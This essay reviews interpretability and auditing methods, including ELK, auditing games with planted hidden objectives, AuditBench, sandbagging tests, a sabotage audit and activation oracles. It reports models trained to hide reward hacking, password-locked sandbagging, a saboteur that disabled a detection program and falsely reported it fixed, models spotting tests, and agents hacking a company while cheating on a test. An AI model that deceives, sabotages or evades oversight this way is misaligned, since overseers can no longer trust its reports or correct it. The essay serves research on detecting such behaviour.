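ARC cares about circuits because a trained network also has a very surprising property. It makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. If such properties always have a reason, the weights contain an explanation of the network's success. This would support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that explanations exist inside networks, but not their hope that people can understand them.

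The conjecture is unproven, and the evidence so far is thin. According to the same essay on ARC's research, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure it is looking for. The essay calls continued failure to find good small examples "a huge red flag".

ARC has made more progress on a related task, estimating a network's average output from its weights without running it on sample inputs. Its method beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. If something similar worked for trained models, it could help auditors estimate the probability of failures too rare to turn up in tests.

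### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC wants a machine to find an explanation of a model and another program to use it, for example to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. It does not aim for explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures most important for safety will be understandable.

Nobody would meet Beisbart's conditions, because no person could reason with the explanation. But an auditor could still know a network's guaranteed accuracy, in the way that Duede and Davey think mathematicians know a theorem through a transparent checking program. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism is false, this may be the only kind of knowledge anyone can have about parts of some networks.

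A checking program answers only the question its designers gave it, so an explanation that nobody reads is most useful to someone who already knows which question to ask. A person who reads the explanation may notice something that nobody asked about. Wu and colleagues' program reported only that it could guarantee nothing for many of their networks. They had to examine those networks themselves to find out what was missing, and they could do this because they understood the interpretation.

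### Several interpretations of one network

Sometimes it is easy to show that an interpretation is wrong. Here are the activations of the second small network for "exclusive or", in which h1 turns on for the first input alone and h2 for the second alone:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations show that this network doesn't also compute "at least one, but not both", though someone who has seen only the outputs might suppose it does. h1 and h2 are both 0 when neither input is on, and also when both inputs are on. The output unit therefore receives the same values in these two cases, so no part of the network detects "both".

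Examining a network's activations can still leave more than one interpretation. Besides counting the interpretations of sub-networks for this function, Méloux and colleagues started from a procedure and looked for units that carry it out. To test a match, researchers copy some of the network's activations on one input into a run on another input and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two procedures on one network with two hidden layers of three units each, and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each procedure.

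The median number of interpretations found through sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the interpretations to one either.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have more than one interpretation. Physicists can describe mechanics in two ways, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, which use different quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. Perhaps an interpretation of a network also only needs to predict what the network does and help people control it. But rival interpretations of a network may match only on the experiments researchers have tried. An auditor needs to choose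 between them only if they differ on something the auditor cares about. If they predict different results for an unusual input or an altered weight, someone can test them.

Researchers' choices about method can also change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that anyone submitting an interpretation to a regulator should first list every analysis a competent researcher could defend, run them all, and report the share that reached the most common conclusion. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis is correct. This is a sensible way to expose fragile claims, though the paper tests it on only one model and one task. A high share would not prove the conclusion, since all the analyses might rest on the same mistaken assumption, and a company could leave inconvenient analyses off its list.

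### Tools that find meaning where there is none

Another way to expose a false interpretation is to apply the tool that produced it where it should find nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers had trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. The probes were very accurate, but this could mean either that the activations represented grammar or that the probes had recognised each word and learned its part of speech themselves.

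Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word a random label from the same list of 45 and kept the label the same each time the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which label belonged to which word. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
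| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it did almost as well on random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second, meaning the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels was larger there.

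Activations may contain grammar even when a probe's selectivity is low, but researchers can't tell whether the probe succeeded because of that grammar, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The random-label control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a different kind of probe that got 74% of random labels right and so looked unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Random labels are easier to memorise when activations clearly identify each word, so a probe's score on them depends partly on the model.

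Researchers have to design a control for each shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will make that run produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

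An untrained network is another useful control. Researchers often interpret activations with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. A language model then describes each pattern in words, and an automatic score measures how well the description predicts when the pattern appears. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to transformers with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

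Sparse autoencoders can get high average scores even on random networks because the text itself has structure. A random network usually gives different activations for "coffee" and "bridge", so a pattern might appear whenever the text mentions coffee. "Coffee" would then be an accurate description of the pattern, even though the network had learned nothing about coffee. A high average score is therefore not enough evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something of value in a trained network, although they may have. For this reason, Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the results with those for random networks.

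### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose holding interpretations to the standards of scientific claims. An interpretation should be *falsifiable*, so that some test could show it to be wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or use somewhat different inputs. It should also be *predictive*, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in untested situations. The demand for falsifiability builds on an argument in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers too often relied on appealing pictures without stating a hypothesis that could fail.

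Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor. Researchers find a unit that makes the model choose the masculine form. It could mean "this person is a doctor", which would be evidence of bias, or "this person is a man", which would not. Both readings fit the training data, so repeating the analysis on that data can't distinguish them. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could, because the unit should activate only if it means "this person is a man".

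They then rate four common kinds of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built around concepts that experts choose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all the standards. Sparse autoencoders rate low on reproducibility because of cases such as when researchers found a pattern in conversations that they linked to a model's refusals, but the pattern did not carry over to ordinary web text.

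These ratings are the judgement of Lee and colleagues, not the result of an experiment, and they apply to methods in general. A particular interpretation can do better than the rating of its method. The Clock account was falsifiable. It implied that the network's score for the right answer would not depend on how far apart the two numbers were, and Zhong and colleagues showed that this was false for one of their networks. Their Pizza account correctly predicted that a network reduced to a single circle would fail on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other. When they made that change, accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the numbers.

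That network had only 3,481 possible inputs, so anyone could have found its failures by trying every input. No one has a complete list of a large model's failures to check a prediction against, but researchers can plant a failure and see whether an interpretation reveals it.

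## What auditors have found in models with planted objectives

Researchers train an objective or a habit into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and then check the auditors' report against it. This lets them tell whether the report is right, even when the auditors report finding nothing.

If people train a program to translate a model's internal state into plain answers, they can check its translations only where they already know the answers.

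### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the pictures from a camera so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted pictures the second model scores highly.

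Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve them because the predicted pictures still showed a diamond. Yet the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. So people would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

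To do so, they add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on such cases. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the pictures and the actions.

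| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases are all like the top two rows, which both reporters answer perfectly, so training does not favour the translator. If the people who label the cases make even one mistake, the simulator reproduces it and scores higher than the translator. But people need the reporter for cases like the bottom row, where the simulator only repeats their error.

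Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure against a method. They do not show that a trained reporter would usually become a simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. It compares two worlds in which the pictures are identical but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, so a human simulator has to answer the same way in both. A reporter could still earn the reward by reacting to some irrelevant difference between the worlds, and ruling that out would require knowing where the diamond was.

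A planted objective gives auditors a case like the bottom row in which somebody does know.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed testing auditors this way, in what they called an auditing game. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training instead of doing what the scores are meant to encourage. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

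This shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model would not reveal when asked. It provides little evidence of how often they would succeed, because all four teams studied the same model. Since that model had a planted objective, the game also could not measure how often teams would report one in a model that had none.

It is also hard to tell from four teams how much each method contributed. A team that has learned the answer can't play the game again with different tools, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an attempt to solve this problem by having AI agents play the game, since they can start afresh as many times as researchers like.

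One agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent won the game 13% of the time, and many of its failures came from sticking to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

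Combining findings from separate attempts is a substantial problem. If each of ten independent attempts had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but in a real audit nobody could look up which of the ten reports was right.

According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools and a search that finds training documents by their meaning were key to winning. Winning therefore didn't depend only on reading the network. An auditor who finds incriminating documents in the training data learns about the model's objective much as one might learn about a hiring network by studying its employer's past decisions. An outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

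Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game with the hidden objective. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps agents may not help people equally.

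### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but gives everyone else normal feedback.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the fourteen behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had shown it. The models then tended to admit the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder method that only supplied good examples of not confessing or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Every combination of behaviour,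 planting method and training against confession was used, which gave 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Black-box tools only send text to the model and collect text from it, while white-box tools read or change its activations. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

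| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many starting texts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies whose first words are fixed, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. They probably worked because the models had learned to hide their planted behaviour when answering as an assistant, and these tools made them write other kinds of text. For example, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped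 identify this behaviour.

White-box tools did help with some models. One version criticised proposals to regulate AI when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in only one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which detected patterns related to regulation and government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the black-box tools that used helpers.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

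These results are weaker evidence against reading activations than they may seem. Without a helper model, the same black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their advantage came from trying a wide variety of inputs. Three of the white-box tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A habit that appears only in discussions of Russian policy may not show up in a model's activations on other subjects, so an auditor who reads activations still has to find an input that brings out the behaviour.

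The agent also failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better. Changing activations to promote honesty made the investigation worse, because models then claimed faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

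The criterion for success in *AuditBench* is also fairly lenient. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one correct one still succeeds. Every model has a planted behaviour, so an agent can't be wrong to suspect one.

### Models that do badly on purpose

A game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute did penalise false accusations. It concerned *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. A developer might release such a model with too few safeguards because it seemed to lack dangerous abilities.

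In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. Two models were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A referee could use the password to confirm that they still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but any of the five could have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

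The investigators had 160 working hours between them. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. Declaring all five innocent would have classified three correctly.

Taylor and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the black-box methods. The opposing team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do better. The models that weren't sandbagging had odd habits that looked suspicious. Probes worked better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But double negatives also triggered them, and the investigators did not know how much to trust the probes. The random-label control for probes would not have solved this, because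 it doesn't test for a distraction added deliberately.

The probes had an advantage over the white-box tools in *AuditBench* because the investigators already knew they were looking for underperformance. Training a probe for a suspected fault is easier than working out from activations which of many possible faults a model has.

In the next phase, the investigators had 80 more hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

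An auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not have to identify sandbagging. They can train the model on a correct answer and then measure what it can do, whatever the reason for its earlier performance. The answer must be to the kind of question the model is failing, since training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals that emerged in training.

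### Sabotage in plain view

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to evade an audit. The test also included two versions that were not trained to sabotage.

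Starting from about 700 instructions, an automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, either with each model or across the whole set. A researcher then had two hours to read its reports and any conversations that looked interesting. He identified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a program for detecting dangerous behaviour. It disabled the detection and reported that the program was fixed.

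The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it combined the results. If five conversations out of 2,100 each scored 10 points higher than the rest, they would raise the average by only 0.02 points. The innocent models also misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

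The researcher caught all three saboteurs, but three successes are compatible with a high failure rate. Someone who missed 63% of such saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. He also missed some evidence. When given the unfinished sentence "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued it with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. A model that had learned to conceal its sabotage, or to behave well whenever it detected a test, would be much harder to catch.

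### Turning activations into answers

If an auditor could simply ask what a set of activations represents, it might not matter so much that a model conceals things in its replies. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. Their oracle receives a question in ordinary language, with placeholders where the other model's activations go. If h is the list of the oracle's own activations at a placeholder, v is the list from the other model, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as arrows in space, then the oracle continues with:

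```
h + |h| · v / |v|
```

This makes the added vector as long as h, whatever the length of v. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so we rescale v = (0, 2) to (0, 5) and add it to h to get (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task. The oracles answered questions about the instructions a model had received (for example, to talk like a pirate), answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The researchers could check all the answers against the text.

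They then tried the oracles on secrets that were not in the text. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

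Other researchers have found oracles frustrating to use. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any good reader of that text would.

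An oracle that does this behaves like the human simulator. It answers correctly whenever the text makes the answer clear, but it won't reveal what the text conceals. The secret-word test is better evidence than most because the prompt doesn't contain the word.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage text inversion during training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Together with several technical changes, this raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. The oracles' answers became more specific, but they still often made things up.

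They also found a fairly easy way to catch invented answers. They asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept only 19.4% of the cases. It works if invented answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it would not catch an oracle that made the same mistake every time. The researchers could measure the filter's accuracy only because they already knew the secret words.

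Another of their results suggests that an oracle, like the models with hidden knowledge of who makes the Volvo B58, can hold information that its ordinary answers don't convey. On one task, an oracle had to say whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. It was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". But when Bauer and colleagues compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" on different examples, it ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time.

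### Checking a description by reversing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both models score higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This way, training doesn't require correct descriptions to learn from, which people don't have for most activations.

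This check doesn't depend on what a person expects the activation to mean. If a description leaves out something important, the other model shouldn't be able to rebuild the activation accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training, although the score didn't require them to be readable.

Rebuilding activations accurately from a description doesn't prove that the description is true. The two models could in principle use "a rainy Tuesday" as a private code for flattery and still rebuild the activations perfectly. Under Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, the words would be informative to a reader that had learned the code and misleading to everyone else. A person or another program therefore needs to test the descriptions by using them in their ordinary sense.

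In an auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the descriptions to agents investigating a model with deliberately planted faults. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. That is encouraging for outside auditors, given how much searching the training data had helped the agents in Anthropic's earlier game.

### Words a model is ready to use

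Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a more direct route from activations to words. Their *Jacobian lens* doesn't need a second language model. It measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words that the model produces, now or later in the text, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

```
J      = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in h)
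scores = W · J · h
```

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, J is a table of average effects, and W is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into a score for each word. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers. Suppose that raising one activation by 1 raises the score for "trick" by 0.3 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. The average effect is 0.2, so if that activation is 5 on a new prompt, it adds 1 to the score for "trick". The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would tend to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it says them in this one.

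As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In a model with a planted tendency to cater to its graders' biases, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, which was disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on these representations to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some tests of the model's conduct, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had been absent. These interventions are much better evidence than a plausible list of words, which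 would not show that the model used the concepts listed.

The lens works with single words or pieces of words, so it may miss an idea that takes a whole phrase, though the paper describes extensions for this. It gives mostly noise in about the first third of the model's layers. It also can't read most of what the model represents, and the model does a great deal of processing without the part the lens can read. A harmful habit that had become automatic might therefore never appear as a word.

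Recognising a clue is also easier for someone who knows the answer. "Reward" and "bias" point clearly to a planted objective once a reader has been told about it, but they could also appear in an innocent discussion of psychology. Auditors who don't know the objective would have to show that they can infer it from such words.

### Planted and naturally arising objectives

Auditors ultimately care about models in which no one has planted an objective, and these methods have found things in such models too. For example, Anthropic's conversation agent drew attention to a tendency in Claude 4 that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The methods can therefore detect more than what experimenters planted, but such discoveries don't show how much they missed.

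*AuditBench* gives a strong reason not to apply success rates from planted behaviours to natural ones. The average success rate for finding the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% in models that had learned them from documents and received the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% in models that had learned them from conversations and received the stronger training. Since the way people plant a behaviour can more than halve the success rate, an objective that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find than the behaviours in either group. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

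Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find because the extra training is short and narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of a model's representations in an interpretable way. Researchers can also compare the model with a copy from before the behaviour was added. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between the two copies' activations, which helped it identify training on risky financial advice. If an objective develops gradually throughout training, there may be no earlier copy that lacks it but is otherwise similar.

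In other ways planted behaviours may be unrealistically hard to find. A model that learned to sandbag for reasons of its own might work out its plan in writing, where an auditor could read it. The UK institute's sandbaggers didn't need to, because people had trained the behaviour in directly. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model capable of reasoning about its strategy might also adapt to attempts to expose it, which a password-locked model can't do.

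A method's failure on planted objectives may be more informative than its success. If it misses a habit that auditors know is there, they have little reason to be reassured when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. But the failure is weaker evidence the harder someone worked to defeat the method. People found the double negatives by searching for something that would confuse the probes, and a model might never acquire such a habit by accident.

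Experimenters describe each planted objective in words before training begins, and they count a finding as correct if it matches the description. Natural objectives may not be describable in this way. These tests therefore can't show whether a method would detect an objective that depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. An oracle would still produce a sentence about such an objective, but it might be only the closest approximation that a human reader would find believable.

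## What an audit needs and what current rules ask for

A real audit has no known answer to check it against, unlike an auditing game, so readers have to judge it by what the auditors say they checked, what they could examine, how often their methods go wrong, how they depend on the developer, and what they left out.

### A claim precise enough to fail

People most want auditors to check claims like "This model has no objective its developer did not intend," but that claim is too vague to check as it stands. Suppose a company trains a model on customers' ratings and the model learns to flatter. The company wanted high ratings but not flattery. To decide whether this refutes the claim, an auditor needs a statement written beforehand of how the company meant the model to behave. The auditor also needs to know which version of the model the claim covers and which tools that version can use.

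An audit also needs a test for whether a model has an objective. A model that deletes a user's files once may have made a mistake. If it deletes files whenever that would hide its errors, and finds another way to hide them when someone blocks deletion, an objective explains its behaviour better.

A single well-confirmed case of this kind establishes that an unintended objective is present. To establish that none is present, auditors have to show that they would probably have found one. How much a clean report is worth depends on three numbers:

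```
P(objective | nothing found) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f))
```

Here p is the probability, before the audit, that the model has an unintended objective. The method misses a share m of such objectives and wrongly flags a share f of models that have none. If p is 10%, m is 50% and f is 5%, a clean report lowers the probability from 10% to 5.5%. If the method misses 87%, as a single agent did in Anthropic's auditing game, a clean report lowers the probability only to 9.2%. Because of false positives, a report that finds an unintended objective is right only about 53% of the time when m is 50%.

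Auditors can currently measure m and f only on models with planted objectives, and nobody knows p. The formula is still useful because it shows that finding nothing means little without an estimate of how often the auditors would have found a problem if there were one.

Auditors increasingly rely on AI to do the searching, which adds another source of error. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these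 agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones fairly takes this as a sign that the study was incomplete, but auditors ought to disclose such weaknesses in their methods.

### What answers alone can show

An auditor with black-box access can send a model any input and read the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access. The auditor can test situations that haven't come up yet, and the same tests work on any kind of model.

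The paper also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same system that people use and it treats the auditor's inputs like anyone else's, which may not happen if the model detects that it is being tested.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues list other problems with black-box audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors choose the inputs, so they tend to find only the faults they thought to look for. Developers who know the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

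An auditor with black-box access also can't test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a filter blocks every reply that contains malicious code. The auditor sees no malicious code, but can't tell whether the model never writes any or the filter caught it all. This matters if the company's own engineers use the model without the filter.

With black-box access, a lucky or persistent auditor can refute the claim that a model has no unintended objectives, but can't confirm it, because a model with such an objective may not have had a reason to act on it yet.

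### What weights and activations add

White-box access lets an auditor read and change a model's weights and activations, and train the model further. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently. An auditor can use gradients, which training uses to adjust weights, to work out how changes in the input would push the model towards a particular failure.

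This is straightforward for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Attacks on language models have to use approximations because words can't change by small amounts, and they often produce strings of nonsense that no person would think of trying. Attackers without access to a model's weights have constructed these strings on an open model and then tried them on a closed one, which has worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

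Auditors can also attack the activations directly. In the nine-number network for "exclusive or", suppose the claim is that the output is never 1 when both inputs are on. With both on, h1 and h2 are both 1. An auditor could ask how far someone would have to shift these values to make the output 1:

| Shift | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 each | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
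| 0.3 each | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |

No shift of 0.2 or less in each unit breaks the claim, so no input that produces activations within that range can break it either. The auditor can establish this without listing those inputs, which is why Casper and colleagues think that attacks on activations can support stronger assurances than attacks on inputs. Attacks on activations can also produce false alarms. The shift of 0.3 makes the network fail, but its units only ever output 0 or 1, so no real input could cause that failure. In a large model, an auditor also can't try every possible shift.

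Further training can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show, as it did with the models that underperformed on purpose. An auditor learns less from it about a model's objectives. A model that writes malicious code after a little extra training could already write it, but may not have been inclined to.

Casper and colleagues illustrate interpretability with a model that might tailor its answers to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of tailoring. An auditor with access to activations can train a classifier on them to detect whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than finding no signs of it in the answers.

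If a classifier can detect the user's political views inside a model, that is only weak evidence that the model panders to them, because any model that understands a conversation about politics will probably represent those views. Failing to detect them is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, but the classifier may have been too simple, just as a weighted sum of inputs can't detect whether exactly one of them is on.

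Casper and colleagues think the most promising way to support a claim that a model lacks some property is to understand its computation well enough to predict what it will do on whole classes of inputs. They accept that nobody has scaled such thorough analysis to large models. Their argument concerns what white-box access makes possible, and current tools don't always achieve it. In *AuditBench*, for example, agents did best with tools that only exchanged text with the model. But an auditor with white-box access can use those tools too, so the main drawback of that access is the time spent on methods that may not work.

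### What training data and records add

The claim includes the words "did not intend", and the weights don't record what the developer intended. Even with a complete explanation of the model, an auditor would still need the developer's own specifications. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to such material, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

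Records can also show where an unintended objective might have come from. If the scoring program in training gave a full score to code that only edited its own tests, auditors have good reason to check whether the model tends to cheat. Internal test results let auditors focus on what the company has not tried. Casper and colleagues add that documents can show whether developers knew about a fault and how they responded, which gives developers a reason to be careful.

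But a training procedure that seems to reward only good behaviour may still produce something else, and records don't show what training actually put into the weights. The three kinds of access do different work on the same claim:

| Access | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model acts on an unintended objective | That it has none, or what causes its good behaviour |
| White-box | Hidden abilities, suspicious representations, inputs that cause rare failures | What the developer intended, or, with present methods, that no such objective exists |
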